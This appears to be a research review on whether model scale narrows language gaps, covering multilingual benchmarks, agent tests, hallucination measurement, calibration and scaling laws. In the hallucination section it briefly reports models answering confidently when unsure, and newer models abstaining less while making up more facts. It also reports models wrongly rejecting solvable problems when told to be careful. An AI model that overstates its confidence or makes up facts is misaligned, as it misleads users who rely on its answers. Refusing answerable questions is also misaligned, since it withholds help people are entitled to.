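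It would be surprising if Gemini understood physics better in 91 languages on average than in English. A likelier explanation is that the English versions are flawed, since GPT-5.5 translated them all and no one has fully checked the translations. Some questions can't be translated meaningfully. The largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0 is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Polish spelling makes little sense in English. The models may also have seen some of the original exams during training, which would raise their scores in the original language.

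As a rough estimate, if Gemini is equally good in both versions and a bad translation makes a question unanswerable, so that a model has to guess, then bad translations of 10% of the questions would explain Gemini's 5.6-point shortfall in English. They would also lower Gemma 3's English score by about 3.8 points at 4B and 4.9 points at 27B, because the larger model would otherwise answer more of those questions correctly. Gemma 3's true gaps would then be about 13.0 points at 4B and 8.9 points at 27B, instead of 9.2 and 4.0.

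On these assumptions, the open-weight models are further behind in other languages than they appear in the table, but most of the narrowing remains. Gemma's gap would shrink by 4.1 points instead of 5.2. The 10% is only a guess, and professional checks of a few thousand translations would give a much better estimate.

### Mathematics, puzzles and grammar

Unlike INCLUDE-2.0, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds that the gap narrows with model size, based on a regression on school mathematics results. It uses 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages, from English and German to Icelandic and Marathi. Each template produces many versions of a problem with different names and numbers, so a model can't recite a memorised answer. Native speakers translated the templates with the help of language models and converted currencies and units to local ones.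 The paper tests several sizes of model from each of several open-weight families.

The regression estimates how the odds of a right answer depend on a model's size, the amount of web text in the language, and other features. Languages with more text generally do better, but this advantage shrinks as models grow (the interaction between size and text is −0.27). If two languages' amounts of web text differ by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a model one standard deviation smaller than average has about 2.8 times the odds of a right answer in the language with more text. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, the ratio is about 1.7.

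Enevoldsen and colleagues also express the handicap as a difference in model size. A model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. But larger size did little or nothing to reduce the handicap for languages whose grammar differs most from English, for example in word order or case marking.

This is better evidence on the effect of size than the INCLUDE-2.0 regression, but it concerns a different ability. The answer to a school mathematics problem is the same in every language, and a model can find it without having stored any facts. The regression also explains only 23% of the variation in which models do well in which languages, so a particular family could easily depart from the trend.

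Two smaller sources broadly agree. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) tests models on program-generated reasoning puzzles. On its hard puzzles, Gemma 3's score in Swahili rose from 17% of its English score at 1B to 62% at 4B and 74% at 12B. Qwen 3's rose from 31% at 1.7B to 58% at 4B and 73% at 8B. Measured in points, the gap first grew in both families. Gemma's went from 2.9 at 1B to 4.0 at 4B and 3.9 at 12B, while Qwen's went from 12.0 to 13.2 and then fell to 8.2. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of whether models follow checkable instructions in 14 Indic languages, the gap with English generally narrowed with size, but performance improved by less than 5 points beyond around 12 to 14 billion parameters.

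Increasing model size seems to help least in languages with almost no text. Chen and Jumelet (2026, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*) tested in 101 languages whether models assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the lowest tier, 36 languages with at most 10 million tokens each in the archive, the largest models of six families scored between 61% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

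Before any later training, TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 62.1% in the lowest tier, and Gemma 4 31B scored 68.6%. In languages with between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens, they scored 88.0% and 97.8% respectively. The models come from different families, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of size within one family. The lowest tier also includes extinct languages such as Gothic, which matter little to users.

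Chen and Jumelet suggest that families may differ because of the training that teaches a base model to follow instructions, which mostly uses examples in high-resource languages. In the lowest tier, this training lowered grammatical accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma 4 31B but by only 0.6 in Qwen 3.5 35B. According to Chen and Jumelet, the drop depends more on how the developer does this training than on model size. Two families could therefore grow in the same way and still end up with different gaps.

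### Agents that use tools

The strongest evidence against narrowing comes from agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. Caciolai and colleagues, at Meta, started with an English test in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. A typical task is to save 13 apartments to a list, work out their average price and email it to a broker. A program checks the agent's actions, and another language model grades the text it writes. The researchers used Gemma 4 31B to translate the tasks and app contents into Spanish, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

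All seven agents in the main comparison did better in English. Each agent attempted every task three times. The share of tasks solved at least once was lower in other languages by 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap in the share of tasks solved all three times was 17.5 points, so people who need a task to work every time are at a greater disadvantage in other languages.

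To study the effect of size, Caciolai and colleagues tested four Qwen 3.5 models, giving each one attempt per task. Three of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The average for the ten other languages, the relative score and the error ratio are calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

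| Model | Parameters in total | Parameters used per token | English | Ten other languages | Absolute gap | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 points | 55% | 1.10 |
| 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 points | 62% | 1.09 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 points | 62% | 1.14 |
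| 397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6 | 18.8 | 12.7 points | 60% | 1.19 |

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The absolute gap rose from 8.1 to 12.7 points because English and the other languages both nearly doubled their scores. But the other languages' score as a percentage of English's changed little, at 55% for the weakest model and between 60% and 62% for the other three.

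Caciolai and colleagues sorted the models by average score, and the gap rises fairly steadily in that order. But the gaps show no trend when the models are sorted by total parameters: they are 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points. Each English score is based on only 640 tasks, so the 4.6-point increase from 8.1 to 12.7 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, assuming the results are independent. Chance could account for a good part of that increase.

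The main comparison also includes a counterexample. Qwen 3.6-27B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its parameters. The 27B model scored higher in English and had a smaller gap, 12.0 points compared with 18.4.

#### What causes the gap in agents?

Caciolai and colleagues used an automated procedure to identify why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. The procedure compared failed attempts with successful English attempts at the same task. It attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the grader. Human reviewers agreed with the results in 128 of 140 cases.

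Some of the translation errors were simple. One task asked for events whose "titles" began with a certain word. The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles, so the agent searched for people's jobs and found nothing. Another task was to delete "my contact from the US" when there were two. In English, the singular prompted the agent to ask which one. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark nouns as singular, and in those languages the agent deleted both contacts. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation error, but a real user writing in Japanese could run into the same problem.

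Nobody has done this analysis for the Qwen models, whose failures may have different causes. Translation errors could still have widened their gap slightly, because such errors lower a model's score only on tasks it would otherwise have solved. About 7% of the tasks that Opus solved reliably in English seem to have been impossible in translation. If the same was true for Qwen 3.5, the errors would have lowered the weakest model's score by about 1.3 points and the strongest model's by about 2.2, which would explain roughly one point of the widening.

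More reasoning effort did not remove the gap either. Caciolai and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 at two high levels of effort in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish. The average gap was 9.2 points at the lower level and 7.8 at the higher. The gap was still 12.4 points on tasks that required a series of actions, though it disappeared on tasks that required adapting to new events. With Qwen 3.5's largest model, high effort gave no better results than low effort. On exam questions, by contrast, more effort often helped the weaker languages most.

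The choice of languages may explain why size made so little difference here. None of the ten is a low-resource language, and a test in Swahili or Yoruba could give a different answer. Hindi and Japanese were the weakest at every size of Qwen 3.5. Both have grammars very different from English, the kind of disadvantage that size failed to reduce in the mathematics test of Enevoldsen and colleagues. Both also use non-Latin scripts. Opus 4.7 often searched for a name in only one script when the app had stored it in another, and Caciolai and colleagues estimate that this lowered its score by about 2 points in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

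### How the same handicap produces different gaps

The absolute gap can widen or narrow as models get larger, even if a language's underlying handicap stays the same. For example, the handicap could be measured as an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer in English divided by the odds in the other language, and this ratio could stay at 2 while a model family improves.

| English score | Other language's score | Absolute gap | Relative score | Error ratio |
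|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9.9 | 8.1 points | 55% | 1.10 |
| 32 | 19.0 | 13.0 points | 60% | 1.19 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 points | 67% | 1.33 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 15.0 points | 80% | 1.60 |
| 90 | 81.8 | 8.2 points | 91% | 1.82 |
| 98 | 96.1 | 1.9 points | 98% | 1.96 |

The absolute gap grows until the English score is a little under 60%, then shrinks. The relative score and the error ratio both rise throughout, but a rising relative score looks like progress while a rising error ratio looks like decline.

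The top two rows nearly match the weakest and strongest Qwen 3.5 models on the agent test. Those models have odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.99, so the handicap is almost the same on this scale. The gap in points widened, as expected when a family with a constant handicap improves from low scores.

The exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0 give a different result. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the odds ratio fell from 1.94 to 1.54 in Llama 3.1, from 1.95 to 1.70 in Aya Expanse, from 1.45 to 1.20 in Gemma 3 and from 1.53 to 1.40 in Qwen 3. In Apertus it stayed at 1.45. So larger models had a smaller handicap in four families, and higher scores alone don't explain the narrowing.

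This also makes Huang and colleagues' coin-toss result less discouraging. They measured only absolute gaps, on tasks where average scores ranged from about 2% to 85%. On the harder tasks, a larger model's absolute gap could grow even if its handicap shrank a little.

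## Do larger models make up fewer facts in low-resource languages?

To measure how often a model makes up facts, researchers have it write its own answers and then check them, because a multiple-choice exam supplies the false answers. This takes more work than a multiple-choice exam and is hardest in languages with little text. Few studies do it for several sizes of the same model. Most find that larger models make fewer false statements in low-resource languages and that the absolute gap in error rates with English shrinks, but the ratio between the two error rates has not clearly fallen in any of them.

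### School questions in two sizes of Llama

In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on 54 questions from school lessons. For each question they chose keywords that a good answer should contain, such as "tilt" and "axis" for the cause of the seasons. Bilingual raters counted the keywords in each answer and scored it for false information, from 1 (none) to 3 (clearly incorrect).

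| Language | Keywords present, 8B | Keywords present, 70B | Incorrectness, 8B | Incorrectness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 97.5% | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 51.2% | 77.3% | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27.3% | 69.3% | 1.93 | 1.44 |

The larger model cut the keyword gap with English by more than half, from 67 points to 28 in Hebrew and from 43 to 20 in Hindi. But the ratio of missing keywords barely changed. Hebrew answers lacked 13 times as many keywords as English answers at 8B and 12 times as many at 70B, while the ratio for Hindi stayed at about 9. Missing keywords are omissions, and the incorrectness score comes closer to measuring made-up facts. By that score, Hindi had almost caught up with English at 70B, but Hebrew had not. English got slightly worse, which is probably noise because there were only 54 questions.

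*CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concludes the opposite, that more scale and more training data do not reduce hallucinations in low-resource languages. Its evidence is that Llama 3.1 70B gave hallucination-free answers to 85% of questions in English but only 24% in Tamil. This result from one model shows a large gap at 70 billion parameters, but not whether smaller models have a larger one. The 500 questions all concern Singaporean culture, and the language experts who judged the answers also counted incomplete ones as hallucinations, such as an answer that explained Singapore's "kampong spirit" correctly but left out its origins.

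The paper's only size comparison, a rough one, suggests that larger models make up fewer facts. Llama 3.1 8B, after ordinary fine-tuning that included English questions about Singapore, gave hallucination-free answers to 2% of the questions in Tamil, 4% in Chinese and 18% in Malay. The 70B model scored 24%, 42% and 50%. The two had different training, so size may not explain all of the difference. Zheng and colleagues also raised the 8B model's Tamil score to 55% by training it to reason in English before answering and to represent equivalent sentences similarly across languages. That is higher than the 70B model's 24%, so at least on this test, a better training method made more difference than a ninefold increase in size.

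### Answers about a supplied passage

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested a narrower skill in models from 0.6B to 70B parameters. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and they measured how often a model's reply included something the passage did not support. To build a detector, they had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers into plausible false ones and mark the words it changed, then trained a small classifier for each language to flag such words. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token.

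| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic | Absolute gap, Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 | 53 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 24 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 | 24 points |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 17 points |
| Cogito-Llama 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 16 points |

The Cogito models are another developer's versions of Qwen and Llama, so only the two Qwen3 models give a like-for-like comparison of size. From 0.6B to 14B, the gap between Icelandic and English error rates fell from 53 points to 24, but the ratio of Icelandic to English errors rose from about 9 to 13. The 13 is rough because the 14B model's 2% error rate in English is only about 20 answers out of 1,000. Across all the models, most of the improvement had come by 12 to 14 billion parameters, and the 70B model did no better than the 32B one. Missing facts can't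 explain the remaining errors, because the answer was in the passage. The models may struggle to read or write Icelandic, or the detector may be wrong.

### Thirty languages and a correction for detector error

The widest survey, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), covered 30 languages and 11 open-weight models from six families. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles in those languages, and the models wrote long answers. A detector model then compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens that looked false.

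Detectors make mistakes, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues corrected the count. If the detector flags H tokens out of N, their estimate of the hallucination rate is

rate = (P × H) ÷ (R × N).

P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are false, and R is its recall, the share of false tokens it flags. Multiplying by P removes the false alarms, and dividing by R adds back the errors the detector missed. If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, about 600 of the flags are correct and the text contains about 800 false tokens, a rate of 8%.

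The corrected average hallucination rates for the 11 models ranged from about 7% to 12% of tokens. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated less overall than models of 1.7 to 3 billion (p = 0.01), but the difference was clear only for Llama and Qwen. The two sizes of EuroLLM did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma 2 hallucinated more than the smaller one. No model exceeded 9 billion parameters, so the survey provides little evidence about large models.

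Models that officially support more languages also hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88. For a correlation that strong, the reported p-value of 0.049 implies only five data points, and the model families differ in many ways besides language coverage. Small models fell further behind large ones as the number of supported languages rose, which is consistent with languages competing for limited capacity in small models.

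Surprisingly, hallucination rates did not correlate with a language's resources, measured by its share of Common Crawl and the number of articles in its Wikipedia. The lowest rate was 5.8%, in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and the highest was 16.8%, in Hebrew. Sindhi speakers do not necessarily get better answers than Hebrew speakers, because the rate counts false tokens rather than failed questions, and the models wrote shorter answers in the languages they knew less well. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not measure whether an answer covered what the question asked, so a vague answer could score very well. The questions also came from different articles in each language.

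*FactNet* shows a steep rise in false answers from high-resource to low-resource languages. From the top tier to the lowest, GPT-4o's false answers roughly doubled, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 27.8% to 48.3% of questions. But the questions may not have been in those languages. The researchers built each one from the English name of a property and the title of its subject, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?". If they asked everything in English, the rise shows that the models know less about facts from smaller languages, and someone asking in one of those languages might get even worse answers.

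### How accuracy can catch up while false answers increase

GPT-4o rarely declined to answer in the *FactNet* experiment, doing so for only 3.5% of questions even in the lowest tier. A model that is better at judging when to decline in English than in other languages can have a small accuracy gap between languages but a large gap in false answers.

| | English: correct | English: declined | English: false | Yoruba: correct | Yoruba: declined | Yoruba: false |
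|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Newer model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 65 | 5 | 30 |

Yoruba speakers used to get false answers as often as English speakers. With the newer model they get them three times as often, even though the accuracy gap between the two languages has fallen from 20 points to 5. The newer model answers more questions correctly in Yoruba, but it has also stopped declining the ones it can't answer.

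Recent Claude models show that a model can become more accurate while also making up more facts, though these results are not broken down by language. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often, and that it sometimes answered confidently when it was unsure. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. If a new model became more willing to answer mainly in low-resource languages, an accuracy score would count the additional correct answers but not show the additional incorrect ones.

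A test that counts correct, wrong and declined answers in each language would settle this question. Anthropic has run one in 12 languages, using questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model got 12.1% of the questions wrong and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. The remaining 33% or so were correct, so when the model gave an answer, it was wrong about 27% of the time. These figures are averages, so we can't tell from them whether the wrong answers cluster in a few languages.

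Telling a model to be more careful can make it reject questions that have answers. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. A prompt that warned of this made every model abstain far more. The multilingual models identified about as many unsolvable problems in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

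### Confidence outside English

To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Researchers check whether this signal is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right, and whether it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. They usually measure this ranking ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

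Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that developers had fine-tuned to pick an option and report a probability for it. On matched questions in 13 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points. A common safeguard is to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. With the threshold set so that 95% of accepted answers were right in English, 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so accepted answers would be wrong twice as often in Tamil as in English.

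Resetting the threshold with 500 labelled questions per language brought accuracy back to 94.9%. But at 95% accuracy the models could accept only 60% of Tamil questions, compared with 85% of English ones. Model size explains little of this, since all 25 models had between 26 and 57 billion parameters. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

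The problem is much worse where accuracy is low. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions and would have to decline the rest. Even if the models' confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, that share would have risen to only 51%, because they got so many questions wrong.

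Rescaling the confidence values cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05. It did not change how many questions the models could safely answer, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. A model's confidence values can therefore be well calibrated and still not separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the AUROC gap between English and the African languages was wider at 32B than at 7B or 8B. From the 1.5B to the 32B version of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, on questions where guessing gives 25%. Grimbly found that AUROC rises with accuracy along roughly the same curve in every language, so AUROC rose more in English because accuracy did. If the curve holds, models should get better at spotting their own errors in Yoruba once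 they start answering Yoruba questions well. Du and colleagues' results fit this, since their more accurate models had an AUROC of 0.89 in English and an average of 0.87 in the other languages.

Part of the weakness in African languages is that hard questions are hard to judge. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC fell to 0.54, lower than in the African languages. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models still answered the African-language versions less accurately, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from poor self-knowledge and how much from harder questions.

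Later training may contribute to made-up facts. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that teaching models to follow instructions left them significantly miscalibrated in low-resource languages that the training data did not include. Such training could make a model more confident in its Yoruba answers without teaching it any facts in Yoruba.

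Made-up facts reach users in answers that sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers with strong expressions of certainty were wrong, and found rates of 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, 39% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 15% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, a high-resource language.

### How weak detectors can create or hide the gap

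Suppose a share p of answers contains a false statement, and the detector catches a share R of those and wrongly flags a share F of the sound answers. The share it flags is then

R × p + F × (1 − p).

The detector will show a gap even where none exists if F is higher in Icelandic than in English, and it will understate a real gap if R is lower in Icelandic.

Thoresen and Smart scored all five models with the same classifier, so if it wrongly flags a fixed share F of sound Icelandic answers, F can't be above 18%, the lowest share flagged for any model. Even at that limit, at least 51% of Qwen3 0.6B's Icelandic answers contained an unsupported claim, against roughly 7% in English. For the two largest models, though, false alarms could account for the whole gap, and Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifiers may overcount, particularly in lower-resource languages. The gap still narrows with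 size for any constant F, because false alarms add more to the flagged share of a model that makes fewer errors.

That argument assumes that detectors catch every model's errors equally well, which may not be true. As Zheng and colleagues improved their models, the errors in Chinese and Malay changed from gross misunderstandings to wrong details, such as a year or road name. A detector is more likely to miss a wrong year than an answer about the wrong subject, so better models may look more reliable than they are.

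Comparisons between languages are less secure, and the most doubtful is Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' finding of no link between hallucination rate and a language's resource level. They had human-labelled test data for only five languages, all high-resource. For the other 25, they tested their hallucination detector on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. In the five languages where they could compare the two methods, the estimated hallucination rates correlated well (0.83), but the detector was much weaker on the human labels. In German its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 on GPT-4's errors and 65.0 on the human labels, and its score on human labels is unknown for languages without them, such as Sindhi.

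The correction formula can also shrink real differences between languages. A detector's precision depends on how common errors are, so it is higher on a text full of planted errors than on ordinary answers. For example, a detector that catches 75% of false tokens and wrongly flags 5% of true ones has a precision of 0.87 on test data where 30% of tokens are false. Using that figure for two languages where 5% and 10% of tokens are actually false gives estimates of 9.8% and 13.8%, so a twofold difference shrinks to 1.4-fold.

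Different detectors can score the same text very differently. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, scored chat replies with two automatic measures of consistency, where higher means more consistent. GPT-4o's replies scored 99.9 and 8.1 in Hindi, and 99.9 and 93.6 in Mandarin. The first measure gave every model between 89 and 100 in all three languages studied, so it could hardly have detected a gap between them.

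Some model-based graders do better. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English, and found that the language of a reply did not affect the grader's score. The Hindi replies therefore scored lower because they were worse. This result may not hold for languages that the grader reads poorly.

The wording of test questions can also make the gap between languages look smaller than it is. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons, and on a Tamil reading test the gap with English fell from 15.3 points to 6.2. Models seem to handle text written or translated by another model better than text from people. GPT-4 wrote the questions for all 30 languages in the survey by Obaid ul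 Islam and colleagues, so that survey probably understates how often models make errors when a Sindhi speaker asks in ordinary Sindhi.

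## What do scaling laws for multilingual training predict?

Comparisons between finished models can't fully separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes developers make. To separate them better, researchers train hundreds of small models, varying one thing at a time, and fit a formula to the results. This formula, called a scaling law, predicts how well a model would do at an untested size or with an untested amount of text. The laws for multilingual training predict that larger models improve in every language. For a language with little text, though, most of the remaining error comes from the shortage of text, which extra parameters can't fix.

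### Loss and the basic formula

Scaling laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the text before it. If a model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 50% after "The capital of Kenya is", its loss on that token is 0.69. At 5% the loss is 3.0, and at 100% it is zero. The reported loss is an average over a large sample of text.

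The usual formula comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their training runs. If α is 0.41, making the model ten times larger cuts the second term to 39% of what it was.

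The terms are added together, so increasing N doesn't change the third. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would still have a loss of E + B ÷ D^β. Developers of English models can usually find more text as they add parameters, but developers working on Swahili soon run out.

### How ATLAS counts text in several languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), a paper for ICLR 2026, is the largest public study of multilingual scaling. It covers 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on text from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. Some were trained on one language, some on two, and others on a mix of up to 420.

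ATLAS keeps the basic formula but replaces D with effective data, which counts how much all the training text is worth to one target language:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other).

D_t is the amount of text in the target language. The middle term covers a few languages that have their own weights, in practice the three that appeared most often in the same training mixes as the target. The last term combines all the other languages. Each weight τ converts tokens of another language into an equivalent number of tokens of the target language. If the weight of Spanish for Catalan were 0.1, ten tokens of Spanish would lower the loss in Catalan as much as one token of Catalan.

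S is a function that discounts repeated text. Developers with a small corpus have the model read it many times, and each full reading is an epoch. If the corpus has U unique tokens and the model processes D tokens in total, then

- S = D, when D is no larger than U;
- S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ], when D is larger than U.

Longpre and colleagues tested ATLAS by fitting it to some of their runs and using it to predict the others. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. ATLAS scored 0.98 on multilingual runs. An earlier law from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) scored 0.67, and the basic formula scored 0.64.

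The difference was larger when Longpre and colleagues held out two model sizes, including the largest, which is the most relevant test for predicting the effects of scale. ATLAS scored 0.89 and the law of He and colleagues scored −0.65, worse than always predicting the average. Most of the advantage came from counting text in other languages at reduced weight. Without that text, ATLAS's overall score fell to 0.70. Giving a few languages their own weights hardly changed the overall score, but raised it from 0.66 to 0.82 on language mixes not used to fit the law.

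### The ceiling on repeated text

The discount for repetition follows from a simple assumption, that each rereading is worth a little less than the one before. Suppose that after x repeats, the next token is worth e^(−λx) of a fresh one. Adding up this value over R repeats gives (1 − e^(−λR)) ÷ λ, which is the fraction in the formula. As R grows, e^(−λR) shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches 1 ÷ λ. So however often the model rereads a corpus of U tokens, it can never get more than

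U × (1 + 1/λ)

effective tokens from it. Any further improvement has to come from more parameters, more text in the language, or text in other languages.

Longpre and colleagues do not give their value of λ, but Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted a function of the same form to English in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters and found that 1/λ was about 15. At that value, each repeat of a corpus is worth about 94% of the previous one, and repetition can make the corpus worth at most about 16 times its size.

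For a model trained only on Swahili, ATLAS's fitted law is

L = 0.00 + 62 ÷ N^0.26 + 247 ÷ D^0.26.

The Swahili part of MADLAD-400 has 770 million unique tokens. With Muennighoff and colleagues' value for λ, repetition lowers the data term as follows.

| Times the model reads the corpus | Effective tokens | Data term of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 billion | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2.9 billion | 0.86 |
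| 16 | 8.1 billion | 0.66 |
| 50 | 11.9 billion | 0.59 |
| No limit | 12.3 billion | 0.59 |

Repeating the training data halves the data term, and further repetition doesn't help. An English model trained on one pass through the 2.8 trillion English tokens in the same collection has a data term of 0.03.

A Swahili model with 8 billion parameters has a size term of 0.17, so even at the ceiling its data term is more than three times as large. The next table starts from this model, which has a total loss of 0.75, and changes one thing at a time.

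| Change | New loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited parameters | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Twice as much unique Swahili text | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as much unique Swahili text | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| A trillion tokens in other languages, at a weight of 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Doubling the Swahili text helps slightly more than making the model twelve times larger. Text in other languages can help a lot even if it is worth only a small fraction of the same amount of Swahili text, because there is so much of it, but the weight of 0.01 is an assumption.

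The table shows what matters within Swahili but isn't reliable for comparing Swahili with English. The same formulas give a Swahili model with 100 billion parameters a lower loss than an English one of that size, 0.67 against 0.72, which is implausible for a language with less than a thousandth as much text. The error probably comes from the fitted E, which is zero for Swahili and 0.67 for English. A value of zero would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. There was probably too little Swahili text for the runs to separate E from the other terms.

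ATLAS also fits a scaling law to models trained on all the languages together, which is closer to how developers build commercial models. In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the size term by 31% in English and 34% in Swahili. For example, going from 8 billion to 80 billion parameters lowers it from 0.54 to 0.37 in English and from 0.56 to 0.37 in Swahili. Rounding in the printed exponents could explain the difference between the two languages. This suggests that adding parameters lowers the loss about equally in both, which would leave any gap that comes from the data term unchanged.

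### Overfitting, and how English text prevents it

ATLAS's formula doesn't allow for the possibility that repeating text makes a model worse. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated English text. In about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the loss ended up higher than after a single pass through the text. No law that treats repeats as a discounted amount of fresh text can predict that result.

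Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the training data. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong's fitted law puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters for a corpus of 500 million tokens, and at 297 million for a billion. Beyond that point, extra compute raises the loss however it is used. Swahili has 770 million tokens, which is between those two corpus sizes, so the 8-billion-parameter Swahili model in the table above would be far too large to train on Swahili alone.

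In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, most of them on a small amount of scarce text mixed with unlimited general English. The scarce text included German, French and Swahili. Reusing it up to 15 to 20 times gave the best results, apparently because the fresh English kept the models from memorising it. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss than smaller ones at every training budget. The largest model had only 805 million parameters.

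By the saturation formula, 20 readings of a corpus yield about three-quarters of the maximum effective data, while the five or six readings that suit a small corpus trained on alone yield less than a third. English text therefore improves a model's Swahili both because some of what the model learns from it carries over and because it lets the model learn more from the Swahili text by reading it more times.

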